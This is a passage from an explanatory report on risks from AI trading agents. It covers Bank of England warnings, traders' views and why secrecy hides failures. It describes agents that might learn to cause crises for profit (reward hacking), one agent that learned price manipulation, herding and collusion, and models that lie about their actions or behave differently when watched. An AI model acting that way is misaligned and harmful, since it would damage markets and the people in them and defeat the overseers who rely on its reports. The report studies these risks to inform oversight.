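The official warning closest to reward hacking came from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. The committee set out its view of AI in the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, an archived news report, the committee was concerned that models might learn that extreme volatility benefits the firms they serve, and then exploit other firms' weaknesses in ways that set off or amplify large price moves.

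An agent could plausibly learn to cause a crisis for profit, but not from replayed prices, which could teach it only that crises are profitable. It would have to learn in a real market or an interactive simulation, and trade on a large enough scale to move prices. Byrd's agent learned to manipulate prices for profit under such conditions, though its goal was not to cause a crisis.

Bank of England officials put more emphasis on herding in 2026. In April, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was testing AI risks with scenario analysis and simulations, and rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding.

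Breeden returned to the subject in a speech on 30 June, warning that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. She also said that some models might depart from their original goals, and compared them to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. The Bank of England was studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, and considering market-wide circuit breakers or emergency stops, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

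Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that in November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, added collusion and the loss of liquidity to the list of dangers. In its assessment that month, the committee again considered how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In the United States, according to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the SEC 13 questions in June about herding and correlated trading by AI agents.

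Herding doesn't require a misspecified reward. A thousand agents, each with a sensible reward and a modest position, could still cause a crash by selling at the same moment. The 2025 warning is therefore more relevant to reward design than most of what followed. Scenario analysis and simulation can show that either danger is possible, but not how often it occurs in real markets.

### What traders think

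In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, a Risk.net report from November, St. Clair (2026) writes that human traders expect to keep their jobs for some time because agents might go rogue and because relationships between people are valuable. Traders know the practical obstacles well, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Mannix (2026) argued in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, published on the same site in September, that risk managers should take a more adversarial approach because of the uncertainty in these systems.

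Some trading firms are testing models without giving them money to trade. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes how a trader at the market maker gave language models the firm's intern exam, then a mock assessment meant for traders with six months' experience. An exam can test whether a model understands a bet, but not how large a position it would take after months of being rewarded for profit.

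### Why a lack of reported cases proves little

Firms have good reasons to keep their results private. A fund with a profitable agent doesn't want competitors to copy it, and a fund that lost money because of a badly designed reward doesn't want to publicize the loss. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that when trading agents start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", according to ThinkAdvisor.

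The public contests may therefore understate what agents can earn. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of the contests and found that the typical model made money in only two. magis, in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, calls the results of public trading bots so far indistinguishable from random. A list of the agents that firms run today would instead make agents look too profitable, because firms shut down the ones that lose heavily.

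Secrecy and short records together can hide a serious problem. Suppose 100 firms each run an agent with a 5% chance of a ruinous loss every year, and only one such loss in ten becomes public along with its cause. The chance of a year without a public case is still about 61%, compared with 100% if every agent were perfectly safe. Such a year should therefore make an observer only slightly more confident that the agents are safe. It also doesn't support the suspicion that firms are hiding failures, since a year without a public case is more likely if there are no failures to hide.

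Position limits make the problem even harder to see. If an agent trained to maximise expected profit loses money while at its bank's leverage cap, the loss looks like an ordinary bad trade to outsiders. Even the bank might not realise that the agent would have taken far more leverage without the cap.
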